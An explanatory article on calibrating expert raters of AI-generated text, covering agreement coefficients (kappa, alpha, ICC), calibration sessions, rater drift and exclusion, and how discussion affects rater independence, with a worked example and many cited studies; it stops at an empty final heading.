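# When one expert can rate machine-generated text alone: calibration, consensus and rater drift

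## Rating machine-generated text and measuring agreement

In expert rating of machine-generated text, people with specialist training score or categorize an AI system's writing using a rubric, or codebook, which is a set of written rules with definitions and examples. For instance, clinicians use rubrics to rate chatbots' medical answers or their replies to people who mention suicide. Two raters can interpret the same rubric differently, so researchers usually have at least two raters score some of the same texts separately, then calculate how well the scores agree. If agreement is good, they often let one rater score the remaining texts.

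That last arrangement is single-rater coding, in which most texts get a score from only one person. It saves a great deal of expert time, but researchers have to assume that this person will score the remaining texts much as a second rater would have. They base that assumption on how well the two agreed on a small set of texts, usually early in the work. How safe it is depends partly on how the raters came to agree and on whether a rater who then works alone starts to score differently.

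### Why experts, and what their time costs

Lay readers can judge whether a reply is polite, but judging whether it leaves out a dangerous drug interaction takes experts, who are scarce and expensive. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate answers to 100 patients' questions. Each question had one answer from doctors and two from language models. The physicians took 239 seconds on average to rate a whole answer and 460 seconds to rate it sentence by sentence. At the faster pace, one physician would need about 66 hours to rate 1,000 answers. Having two physicians rate every answer would take about 133 hours in total, but if both rated the same 100 answers and one rated the other 900, the total would be about 73 hours.

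Comparing successive versions of a system multiplies the number of ratings needed. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, tested seven versions of an AI system that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. Twenty clinicians wrote the scoring criteria for 823 cases, but a language model applied them, because the design required more than 216,000 scorings. Shah and colleagues write that expert judgement is widely held to be the gold standard but does not scale.

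Language models now do much of this rating, and sometimes they match experts well. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users on five dimensions of safety. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.76 to 0.81 between the clinicians and each of four models used as judges. Agreement was less consistent in a comparison by Williams and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), where the best of five model judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a model against physicians separately on each criterion. That check requires trustworthy expert scores, so researchers must decide how far to rely on one expert whether that expert rates the whole collection or only the texts used to check a model.

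### The usual procedure

In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) followed the usual sequence closely. They studied 17,930 turns of conversation between a GPT-4o agent and people thinking about their careers. They began with a rubric, which listed nine moves for the agent's side, such as asking an open question, praising or giving advice. A turn counted as a "challenge" only if the agent raised a doubt that the participant had not voiced.

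Two coders then held a calibration session, in which they each coded the same 40 turns, compared results and revised the rubric where they had disagreed. Afterwards they separately coded an overlap sample of 200 new turns, 100 from the agent and 100 from participants. An overlap sample is a set of texts that two or more raters score separately so that researchers can measure their agreement. The turns have to be new because the coders already know each other's opinions of the practice texts. For the same reason, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), which checked an automated judge against a human coder, excludes the 11 replies that the coder had worked through with the team. The coder coded the remaining 100 without seeing the judge's codes or knowing which chatbot had written each reply.

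Researchers should compute agreement from the scores raters gave before discussing the texts, because raters who settle on one score in discussion will always match. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026), a study of what students typed to an AI system, follows a typical sequence. Two researchers drafted codes from about 30% of the prompts, tested them separately on another 5%, resolved their differences in discussion, and then separately coded a further 10%, agreeing on 92.7% of these. They discussed the remaining disagreements until they reached consensus, and the team applied the codebook to the rest of the prompts. Some studies instead use adjudication, in which a further reader's score settles the dispute.

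A single agreement figure for a whole rubric is seldom enough, because agreement varies with the criterion and the unit of text. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated single sentences rather than whole answers (0.90 against 0.74, on a chance-corrected scale), but less about relevance (0.32 against 0.71). It is therefore hard to know in advance whether rating smaller units will raise or lower agreement.

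The next step is to divide the remaining texts. Hallgren (2012), in *Computing Inter-Rater Reliability for Observational Data*, describes double coding a subset and using single coders for the rest as a standard design when ratings are costly. Hallgren also notes that studies commonly set in advance the level of agreement coders must reach in training. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, justifies single coding on the grounds that raters who have learned to interpret the scale the same way provide essentially the same information, so there is little point in collecting it twice. Stemler would still have both raters score about 30% of the later texts to show that they are not drifting apart, but many studies skip this check. In *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations* (2026),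 for example, two analysts double-coded student talk about one engineering problem and a single researcher then coded the rest, with limited resources given as the reason.

### A worked example

Suppose that researchers collect 1,000 chatbot replies to health questions, 500 from each of two systems, and want to know which system gives unsafe advice more often. (The study is invented.) Two clinicians agree on a rubric, practise with it, and then separately mark each of 100 further replies as unsafe or not:

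| | Second clinician: unsafe | Second clinician: not unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: unsafe | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| First clinician: not unsafe | 3 | 86 | 89 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

The two clinicians gave the same verdict on 8 + 86 = 94 replies, so raw agreement is 94%. They would have agreed on some of these by chance. Each clinician marked 11% of the replies as unsafe. If they had assigned those marks at random, both would have chosen "unsafe" for 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.2% of the replies and "not unsafe" for 0.89 × 0.89 = 79.2%, for a total agreement of about 80%.

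Cohen's kappa is the agreement that two raters reach beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have reached beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.940 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.136 / 0.196, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than they would by chance.

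The gap between 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.69 comes almost entirely from the base rate, the share of texts to which the category applies. Because unsafe replies are so rare here, chance agreement is only 20 percentage points below perfect agreement, and each extra disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.05. If half the replies had been unsafe, with the same six disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.88. A second clinician who marked every reply as not unsafe would agree with the first on 89% of them, but kappa would be zero.

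Nepal and colleagues found praise in about half of the agent's turns, and their published figures for it work out to 86% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.72. Challenge was very rare, and it had higher raw agreement, at 93%, but a kappa of 0.34. They attribute the low kappa to rarity and also report an adjusted version, PABAK, which always sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no code at 50% and gives 0.86 for challenge.

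A serious objection to PABAK is that for two categories it equals an older coefficient, S, which Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) reject in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* because rarely used categories inflate it. The clinician who finds nothing would earn a PABAK of 0.78. The counts behind the challenge code also look worse than its 0.86 suggests. If both coders rated all 100 agent turns, only one set of counts for a rare code fits both published coefficients: both coders marked two turns as challenges, and one of them marked seven more. One coder therefore found nine challenges and the other two. That is a difference in severity, the tendency to flag more faults (or score lower) than others do on the same texts, though with counts this small it could be partly luck. When the rare category is the point of a study, as unsafe advice usually is, readers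 are better served by the plain counts next to kappa. In the invented study, those counts are 14 replies flagged by at least one clinician, 8 of them by both.

### Scores on a scale, and more than two raters

Basic kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. If the clinicians scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 7 (dangerous), a 6 against a 7 would count as no better than a 1 against a 7. The usual measure for such scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts rather than from raters or error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate this ratio with hypothetical measurements of how far six spines bend. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43.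 The ICC therefore drops when the texts deserve similar scores, even if the raters are as careful as before. This is a risk with machine-generated text as systems improve. Shah and colleagues found that their system's median score rose from 84% to 95% across versions, and they warn that agreement is hard to study when scores cluster at the top of a scale.

An ICC can also measure either consistency or absolute agreement. Two clinicians have perfect consistency but imperfect absolute agreement if one scores every reply exactly one point higher than the other does. A study that gives half the texts to each clinician needs the ICC for absolute agreement, because a difference in how severely the clinicians score could otherwise look like a difference between the texts.

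Researchers must also state whether the ICC describes one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. The average is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel. In Hallgren's example, three coders rate empathy in ten cases, and the ICC is 0.96 for their average but 0.90 for a single coder. The gap is small because the coders hardly differed, and it widens with noisier raters. The choice depends on how the study will use the scores. If one person will score most of the texts, researchers should report the single-rater ICC, even if several people scored the overlap sample, because the average-rater ICC would overstate the reliability of most of the data.

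Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement on both categories and scales. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and it can weight disagreements by their size. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale, with 41 of the 200 possible ratings missing. Alpha is 0.76 if small disagreements count less than large ones, and 0.48 if all disagreements count equally. In the invented study, the two clinicians produced 200 marks, 22 "unsafe" and 178 "not unsafe", and disagreed on six replies, so alpha is 1 − (199 × 6) / (178 × 22), or 0.70.

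That is practically the same as kappa. The two coefficients differ when raters use a category at different rates, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate and alpha calculates it from the pooled marks. Hayes and Krippendorff criticize kappa because a systematic difference between raters, which is evidence of unreliability, can raise it. They are right about the direction, but the effect is often small. On the counts inferred above for the challenge code, where one coder flagged more than four times as many turns as the other, kappa is 0.34 and alpha is 0.33. Looking at the table of counts would have revealed far more than switching coefficients.

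### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how often raters give the same text the same score. Reliability is the broader question of whether other raters, or the same raters on another day, would produce the same scores. Neither shows whether the scores are correct. Accuracy is how closely scores match a trusted standard, and validity is whether they capture what the researchers set out to study. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) distinguishes a reliable measure, which gives the same answer, from a valid one, which gives the correct answer.

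The four counts cannot show whether both clinicians made the same mistake or whether the rubric itself is flawed. If both overlooked the same dangerous dose in five replies, those five would be among the 86 that neither marked as unsafe, and would raise the agreement figure. If the rubric defined unsafe advice as recommending a drug without mentioning a doctor, the clinicians could apply that definition identically and both pass a reassuring reply that keeps someone with chest pain at home.

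Researchers rely on agreement mostly because they have nothing better. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, ranks three kinds of evidence. Accuracy against a standard is the strongest, but standards are rarely available, and a study that had one for every text would not need raters. Agreement between people who work independently, without knowledge of or pressure from each other's scores, is second. The weakest is stability, one rater's ability to repeat earlier scores.

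Stability, meaning whether a rater applies the same standard over time, is separate from agreement between raters. A clinician can be steady and still disagree with a colleague throughout a study. Two clinicians can also agree closely in the first week and apply a stricter standard in the fifth, which an overlap sample from the first week cannot show. Stemler makes the general point that reliability belongs to particular judges using a particular instrument at a particular time, so a rubric that gave reliable ratings in one study will not necessarily do so in another. To measure stability, the same rater has to rate the same texts twice. Bologna and colleagues had each physician re-rate six question-and-answer pairs at the end of the job, but this was too few to support any conclusion.

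### Cut-offs

Most published studies translate their coefficient into a word, using one of a few scales:

| Measure | Scale | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Landis and Koch (1977) | up to 0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Alpha | Krippendorff | 0.800 or more customary; 0.667 the lowest limit for tentative conclusions |
| ICC | Cicchetti (1994) | below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 or more excellent |
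| ICC | Koo and Li | below 0.5 poor; 0.5–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.9 good; above 0.9 excellent |

These scales are conventions. Landis and Koch called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary", as McDonald and colleagues point out, and Koo and Li say that no standard values exist for an acceptable ICC. The scales also disagree with one another. An ICC of 0.80 is excellent on Cicchetti's scale but only good on Koo and Li's. The kappa of 0.69 in the invented study is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, while an alpha of 0.70 permits only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Each label also describes an estimate with a margin of error, and Gwet (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design on the Analysis*, recommends that researchers account for that error before choosing a label.

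A single kappa threshold is also harder to meet for some categories than for others. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* analyses only codes with a kappa above 0.60, which excludes, among others, the code for whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot (0.28). When both raters use a category for half the texts, 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. When they use it for 11% of the texts, as in the invented study, they need 92%. Stemler concludes that kappas from different items or studies are comparable only if the base rates are the same. The chatbot study had also drawn extra replies with uncommon behaviours. This was a sensible way to get enough of them to check, but those behaviours were therefore more common in the sample used to calculate kappa than in the full collection.

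Software routinely reports whether an agreement coefficient differs significantly from zero, but this isn't a useful standard because trained raters almost always meet it. Hayes and Krippendorff call the comparison irrelevant, because researchers who want to rely on their data need to know how far the scores are from perfect agreement and whether their conclusions hold despite the disagreement.

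## Running a calibration session

A kappa from an overlap sample measures agreement between raters who have already trained together, so its meaning depends on how they trained. The calibration session is also the last time researchers can easily fix the rubric, because no one has scored the real texts yet.

### Choosing the practice texts

The practice texts should stay out of the analysis. In the invented study of 1,000 health replies, the researchers might set aside 20 replies, ten from each system, and analyse the other 980. The practice set needs replies from both systems, because clinicians who practise on only one system's replies will make rulings that fit those replies and may have to make up new ones while rating the other's.

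Only about 11% of the replies in that study are unsafe, so picking the 20 at random would yield about two unsafe ones and teach the clinicians little about where "unsafe" begins. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) used a better method, choosing two examples with high scores, one in the middle and two with low scores for each of six aspects of the feedback. This requires scoring the texts beforehand. In the surgical study, a language model did the scoring, and the two human raters did not see its scores.

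Borderline texts deserve extra places in a calibration session. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, had four experts score about 175 school essays and kept only those on which at least three of them agreed. Trained raters still did worse on the essays where the experts had differed. On style, raters who had trained at their own pace had an estimated 77% chance of matching the experts' final score if the experts had been unanimous, and 65% if they had been a point apart. The experts had disagreed on at most a third of the training essays, and Raczynski suggests testing whether a larger share would help.

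### From separate scores to written rulings

Researchers should look for gaps in the rubric before they spend experts' time on it. For this reason, *Thomson* (2026), which sets out a general workflow for expert annotation, recommends revising the draft guideline before the calibration round. It also recommends that experts score independently before any discussion. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), graduate students rating insights drawn from charts instead went through a pilot sequence together and discussed how they interpreted each part of the rubric. This is quicker, but raters who hear a colleague's interpretation first may never discover that theirs differed.

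Once the scores are in, researchers need a rule for which disagreements to discuss. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five chatbots' answers about lung cancer survival. Its raters reviewed every reply whose safety they disagreed on, and every reply whose accuracy or empathy scores differed by two or more points on a five-point scale. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, two raters score ten responses and discuss any scores that differ by two or more points on a scale from 0 to 3.

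A two-point rule saves time, but it misses consistent differences in how severely raters score. If one clinician scores every reply one point lower than the other, no reply triggers a discussion. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* therefore also tells raters to look for systematic biases. The simplest way is to compare each rater's average score.

The discussion should produce a rule that raters can apply to other texts, since an agreed score for one text is of little further use. Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) give examples in *Interrater reliability of motor severity scales for hemifacial spasm*, a study in which six clinicians rated videos of patients with facial spasms. Two of the scales referred to "fluttering" without defining it, and the clinicians agreed that it meant blinks in rapid succession, sometimes without the eye opening fully in between. The team also added a zero to two scales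 that lacked one, because clinicians who saw no symptoms had variously entered 0, 1 or "not applicable".

Someone then has to write the ruling into the rubric. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models clarify scientific problems, one expert scored five practice cases for which the team had already agreed on expected scores. Where the expert differed, the team reworded the rubric and kept the expected scores. The surgical feedback study added some practice cases to the rubric as worked examples. An unwritten ruling is a particular risk in single-rater coding, because a rater working alone has no colleague to remind them of it.

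### Testing on fresh texts

Raters who discuss 20 replies and then score the same 20 again will agree on nearly all of them, but this doesn't show that they would agree on new replies. They remember the answers, and the rulings they have just written to fit those replies may not settle other cases.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) shows how much agreement during calibration can differ from agreement in independent coding. Two raters drafted a codebook together and calibrated it over three rounds, until they no longer disagreed about how to apply it. The researchers then froze the codebook, and the raters coded further responses without discussion. On 100 responses drawn at random, kappa was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.96), which is good agreement but well short of the unanimity the raters had reached by the end of calibration.

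Fresh texts are less suitable for measuring how much training changed agreement, because kappa and the ICC both depend on the mix of texts. In *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), five raters labelled emotions in the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from 0.09 on the batch before a calibration workshop to 0.31 on the batch after it, but some of the rise may reflect an easier second batch. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by having clinicians rate the same 45 patients before and after training. The training used five other patients, one for each level of severity.

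### Three recent studies of AI systems

Like the lung cancer study, two other 2026 studies describe their calibration in some detail. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), people rated recorded conversations with a customer-service voice agent on eight dimensions. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), trainee clinicians rated language models' replies to people in counselling, looking for replies that do the user's thinking for them.

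| | Lung cancer answers | Voice agent | Counselling replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Five health professionals | Three contracted annotators | Seven clinical trainees, six kept |
| Practice material | Number not reported | Five sessions | Two rounds of about 400 scores per rater |
| Discussion | Safety splits, larger gaps on scales, inconsistent readings | One moderated meeting on all eight dimensions | One workshop between the rounds |
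| Rubric | Changes not reported | Unchanged, with informal notes | Fixed by three experts |
| Test before main scoring | None reported | None reported | Second round, compared with experts' scores |
| Hours | Not reported | Not reported | 40 for experts and manual, 15 for reviewer training, 163 for main scoring |
| Agreement | Kappa 0.89 for safety; ICC 0.82 to 0.89 for other ratings | Alpha −0.15 to 0.08 | 78.8% match with experts; 75.6% between reviewers |

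The agreement figures for the first two studies come from the main scoring, and those for the counselling study come from its second practice round. The tasks also differ too much for the table to show which calibration method works best. Jiang and colleagues do not report agreement before calibration, so it is unclear how much the session contributed. Their rubric probably helped, since it listed seven faults that made an answer unsafe, and the raters had a reference standard drawn from clinical guidelines.

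The voice-agent result suggests that one calibration meeting may not be enough. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the near-zero alphas mostly to scores bunched at the top of the scale, which does depress alpha. That explanation fits accent handling, where the average score was 4.88 out of 5, but not the audio quality of interruptions, where the average was 3.20 and all three raters were within a point of one another in only 18% of sessions. On speech clarity, one rater averaged 3.74 and another 4.85. A second practice round on new sessions would probably have exposed differences this large before the raters scored all 209 sessions. The five practice sessions also could not cover the 13 combinations of accent and conditions in the main set.

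In the counselling study, training and calibration took up about a quarter of the paid rating hours. Among the six reviewers who were kept, the average match with the experts rose from 74.2% to 78.8% between rounds. How strong a test this was depends on whether the second round used new texts. Badawi and colleagues describe the two sets of texts as different in one place, but elsewhere refer to ten shared turns of conversation.

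### What training achieves

Most experiments on rater training come from other fields. The usual method is frame-of-reference training, in which raters study a rubric, see examples that experts have scored, then practise scoring others. Raczynski reviews this literature, including a 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt. The meta-analysis covered 29 studies, mostly of job-performance ratings, and found that frame-of-reference training greatly improved accuracy. An older method, which warned raters against habits such as leniency, did worse. In Pulakos's 1984 experiment with 108 students, those who received only the warnings spread their scores more widely but were the least accurate group.

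Raczynski tested whether group discussion adds anything to rater training by randomly assigning 66 experienced essay raters to one of two kinds of training, which 62 finished. Both groups studied the same 18 scored examples and ten practice essays for each of four aspects of writing. One group discussed them together with a trainer, while members of the other worked alone and each met twice with a trainer. All of them then scored 50 new essays.

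Raters who trained together and raters who trained at their own pace both matched the experts' scores about 70% of the time. Training together took nine hours, while most self-paced raters took about six. The only significant difference was in scoring organization, where raters who had trained together did worse than self-paced raters on essays the experts had disagreed on. There was no untrained group, so the experiment cannot show how much either method helped.

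The result should apply to studies of machine-generated text that already have a mature rubric and a set of examples with expert scores and explanations. New studies seldom have these, and their raters meet partly to write the rubric. Self-paced training cannot replace that discussion, though it could prepare raters who join later.

For experienced clinicians the evidence is weaker. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the single-rater ICC rose on all five scales after consensus training:

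| Scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jankovic | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| HSGS | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Lee | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Chen | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Tunc | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Lee and colleagues judged none of the gains significant, because the confidence intervals before and after training overlapped, and they suggest that future studies could skip the training. This goes too far, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is significant. A test that accounted for the same clinicians rating the same patients twice would have been more sensitive. The gains might be real, but we can't attribute them to training alone because the team simplified the scales' wording at the same time.

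That study's finding on severity matters more for single-rater coding. Some clinicians scored more severely than others before training, and this pattern remained afterwards, though it was weaker. Raczynski describes a similar result from Weigle (1998), whose 16 essay raters became more self-consistent with training but still differed in severity. In a study of 21 physicians included in the review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a 90-minute workshop made raters stricter but no more accurate.

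Short training can work when raters don't know what the numbers on a scale mean. In an experiment with 75 professors, *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler and colleagues, 2015) found that an 11-minute training video raised correct knowledge of the scale from 35% to 74% and improved agreement, for experienced and new reviewers alike. But gains may fade. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at a medical journal in which a self-taught package improved reviews temporarily and a taught workshop did not improve them.

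### Selecting raters, and dropping them

Many projects make raters pass a test before they start. The largest study of such a test is *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), which covers 1,329 raters of short school answers and 644,670 scores they gave to answers that experts had already scored. To qualify, raters had to match the experts' scores on 70% of the answers in at least one of two sets of ten. Raters who did better on the test were later slightly more accurate. Answers were scored from 0 to 2, and raters who had been two points off at least once in the test later had an average error 0.02 points larger than that of other raters. The overall average error was about 0.16 points. Experience, level of education and current work as a teacher made no difference.

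The link between test and later accuracy is weak partly because the data include only people who passed. Ten texts is also a very small sample. A rater who matches the experts on 60% of texts in the long run has a 38% chance of passing one set and a 62% chance of passing at least one of two, ignoring the rule that a two-point error fails a set. A short test can screen out people who have badly misunderstood the rubric, but passing it does not show that someone is accurate enough to work alone.

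Researchers also drop raters after practice rounds. Badawi and colleagues removed the one reviewer whose match with the experts fell between rounds, from 69.9% to 69.0%. This raised the published second-round average only slightly, from 77.4% to 78.8%. The timing of the exclusion mattered more, because dropping the weakest rater after the first round would have removed a different reviewer, who was able to learn the rubric and rose from 68.3% to 76.1%.

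Removing whoever disagrees will usually raise agreement, even when that person is right. Suppose two of three clinicians pass a reply that omits a warning about alcohol and the third flags it. The third may have misread the rubric, or may be the only one who knows the drug well. Comparing raters with an expert standard, as the counselling study did, is a fairer way to decide whom to exclude than comparing them with each other, though it still favours the experts' interpretation. *DementiaBank-Emotion* had no such standard for its recordings of healthy speakers. Its four raters marked 5% to 26% of the material as emotional, and the researchers excluded one of the two newcomers for agreeing poorly with the rest. They had not held a calibration workshop for that material, so they could not know whether discussion would have resolved the difference.

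Researchers should ask a dissenting rater for reasons before deciding whether to exclude them, set the exclusion criterion in advance, and report agreement both with and without that rater's ratings.

### When to stop, and what to do if agreement stalls

Studies set different rules for when calibration can end. *ADAPTS* (2026), a study of automated symptom ratings, required its clinical raters to reach an ICC of 0.8 before data collection. *Development and Evaluation of a Component Level Implementation Fidelity Rating System*, which concerns a parenting programme, required trainees to rate at least six sessions and reach an average ICC above 0.70 with a lead rater. One trainee never met this standard and contributed no ratings.

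Rules that combine kappa with raw agreement need care because they can let a code with a low kappa pass. In *Audio Video Verbal Analysis (AVVA) for Capturing Classroom Dialogues* (2026), coders get more training only if both kappa is below 0.4 and raw agreement is below 80%, so high raw agreement on a rare category is enough to pass. The "challenge" code in the study by Nepal and colleagues would have passed, with 93% agreement and a kappa of 0.34.

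If raters can keep trying until they pass, some will eventually pass by luck. A sensible rule would require a minimum number of practice rounds, a threshold for each important category and a final test on new texts. The researchers would report the result of that test whatever it was.

If agreement stops improving, researchers should look at which categories raters confuse. When one category covers several faults, splitting it may help. For example, one clinician might mark a reply unsafe because it gives a wrong dose, while another marks a reply unsafe because it fails to recommend a doctor. With separate codes, researchers could see that the two clinicians are applying different standards.

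When raters cannot reliably tell two neighbouring categories apart, the usual remedy is to merge them. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people coded a language model's output on five levels with a kappa of 0.45 or 0.54 (the paper gives both), and merging the levels into two raised it to 0.68. Badawi and colleagues treated some adjacent scores as equivalent, which raised average agreement between reviewers from 69.3% to 75.6%. Merging can never lower raw agreement, so an increase after merging is not evidence that raters understand the texts better. Merging is reasonable only if the research question does not depend on the lost distinction. Otherwise a study might report excellent agreement on whether replies are "acceptable" when its purpose was to separate mildly unhelpful advice from dangerous advice.

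Sometimes neither remedy works. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, physicians reviewed medical reports with a tool that its developers had tested and revised. The physicians had trained in its use but still reached only fair agreement on the main criterion. If experts understand the rubric and can explain why they differ, more practice may only teach them to give the same answer. Researchers should then treat the disagreement as a finding about the texts, have at least two experts score the disputed category throughout, and report how often they differed.

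## What discussion does to the independence of raters

When two raters disagree and then talk, one may point out a sentence that the other missed, or one may give way because the other is more senior or insistent. Both conversations end in matching scores, so an agreement figure calculated afterwards is the same in either case. How informative that figure is depends on when the raters talked and which scores the researchers kept.

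### Three uses of discussion

Raters learn the rubric through discussion in a calibration session. They then score new texts separately, so their scores for those texts are independent. But both raters apply the same rulings from the session, so a mistaken ruling will cause them to make the same error.

Raters who have worked separately can also discuss their disagreements and agree on final scores, but only their first scores are independent. In the invented study of health replies, resolving all six disagreements this way would raise kappa from 0.69 to 1, even if one clinician gave in every time without rereading the replies.

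Some teams instead read each text together and agree on one score from the start. This leaves no separate scores from which to calculate agreement, and it uses two experts' time to produce one judgement per text. The method may suit a handful of very hard texts, but it cannot justify single-rater coding because it gives no evidence of how either expert would score alone.

For *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group conversations about chess puzzles, 12 candidates for annotation work each labelled 34 utterances, then saw the reference labels and revised their own. Their average kappa against the reference rose from 0.49 to 0.88, and the share of utterances on which all three labels matched it rose from 35% to 84%. *DeliChess* warns that the later figures measure how the candidates responded to the reference rather than their independent reliability. The same caution applies to raters who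 revise after hearing a colleague, with the added problem that the colleague may be wrong.

### Four panels and one pool of grant applications

A single team cannot tell whether its discussions bring raters closer to a sound reading of the rubric or only closer to each other. To find out, several groups have to discuss the same material. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) set this up in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, with 42 scientists who had reviewed grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

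The scientists formed four panels of 8 to 12 members, which reviewed cancer research applications from a shared pool of 25. Within a panel, three reviewers read each application and separately scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed only the half of its applications with the best average scores. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members recorded theirs privately.

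Pier and colleagues measured agreement among the three reviewers within each panel, and agreement between the panels' average scores for the same application:

| Krippendorff's alpha | Before discussion, all applications | Before discussion, discussed applications only | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels (average) | 0.090 | −0.224 | 0.553 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | −0.012 | 0.095 |

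In their main result, which compares the first and last columns, alpha within panels rose from 0.090 to 0.553, while alpha between panels fell from 0.231 to 0.095. Comparing the four panels shows that an application's score still depended heavily on which panel discussed it. Data from just one panel would have suggested that discussion had made the scoring much more reliable.

The evidence that agreement fell between panels is weaker than the evidence that it rose within them. The initial alpha of 0.231 covers all the applications, but only the better half received final scores. Pier and colleagues report in a note that, for the discussed applications alone, alpha between panels was −0.012 before discussion, so it rose slightly but stayed close to zero.

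A second test avoids this problem by using the same applications before and after discussion, the 12 that at least two panels discussed. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). But the gap before discussion excludes panels that scored an application too poorly to discuss it. For one application, the four panels' first averages were 2.3, 3.3, 4.3 and 5.0, but only the two panels with the lowest (best) averages discussed it, so its gap counts as 1.0 instead of 2.7. Including every panel that scored the 12 applications gives an average gap of about 1.3 before discussion, the same as afterwards. Including more panels tends to widen the gap, so this comparison isn't exact either, but it leaves little evidence that discussion increased disagreement between panels.

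The evidence does show that discussion made each panel far more unanimous without bringing the panels closer to one another. Discussion also did not improve reliability in a Finnish experiment, cited by Pier and colleagues, in which 30 reviewers, randomly assigned to two panels, assessed the same 65 applications. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* reports that in earlier research on peer review, discussion raised agreement within groups, but agreement between groups did not improve and often fell.

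### How a group decides what a score means

NIH gives each number on its scale a one-word label, such as "exceptional" or "outstanding", and leaves reviewers to decide what the labels mean. Pier and colleagues recorded the meetings on video and found 71 moments at which reviewers justified a score or challenged someone else's, with each panel working out its own meaning for the numbers. In one panel, three reviewers each gave a final score of 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very high score for the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed to 5. In another panel, a member thought that a colleague's lukewarm summary sounded more like a 5 than the 4 he had given, and the colleague agreed that he was using the 4 to encourage the applicants.

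Challenges and changed scores had a correlation of 0.98, but this was based on only eight data points, and Pier and colleagues caution against strong inferences. The panels were mock ones with no money at stake, although 78% of the reviewers who answered a survey found the meeting very similar or identical to a real one. All the discussed applications had scored well beforehand, which in itself lowers alpha.

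Rubrics for machine-generated text are often more specific than the NIH scale. A list of seven faults that make an answer unsafe gives a team less room to invent its own standard than a nine-point scale with one-word labels does. But most studies using these rubrics have only one team, so nobody learns whether a second team with the same rubric would have settled on a different standard.

A new annotator can partly substitute for that second team. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones to judge whether items expressed stigma about mental illness. The new annotator found stigma in 67% of the items, compared with 30% and 25% for the other two, and chance-corrected agreement with them was only 0.08 and 0.11. The new annotator may have had an unusually low threshold, or the returning annotators may have shared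 an understanding that the written guidelines did not convey. The researchers then revised the guidelines.

Researchers can check whether a team's shared standard is in the written rubric by giving the rubric to an expert who attended none of the discussions. If that expert agrees with the team's members about as well as they agree with one another, it probably is. If not, a replacement rater would have trouble taking over the work, and readers of the study would have trouble knowing what its scores mean.

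### Forced agreement

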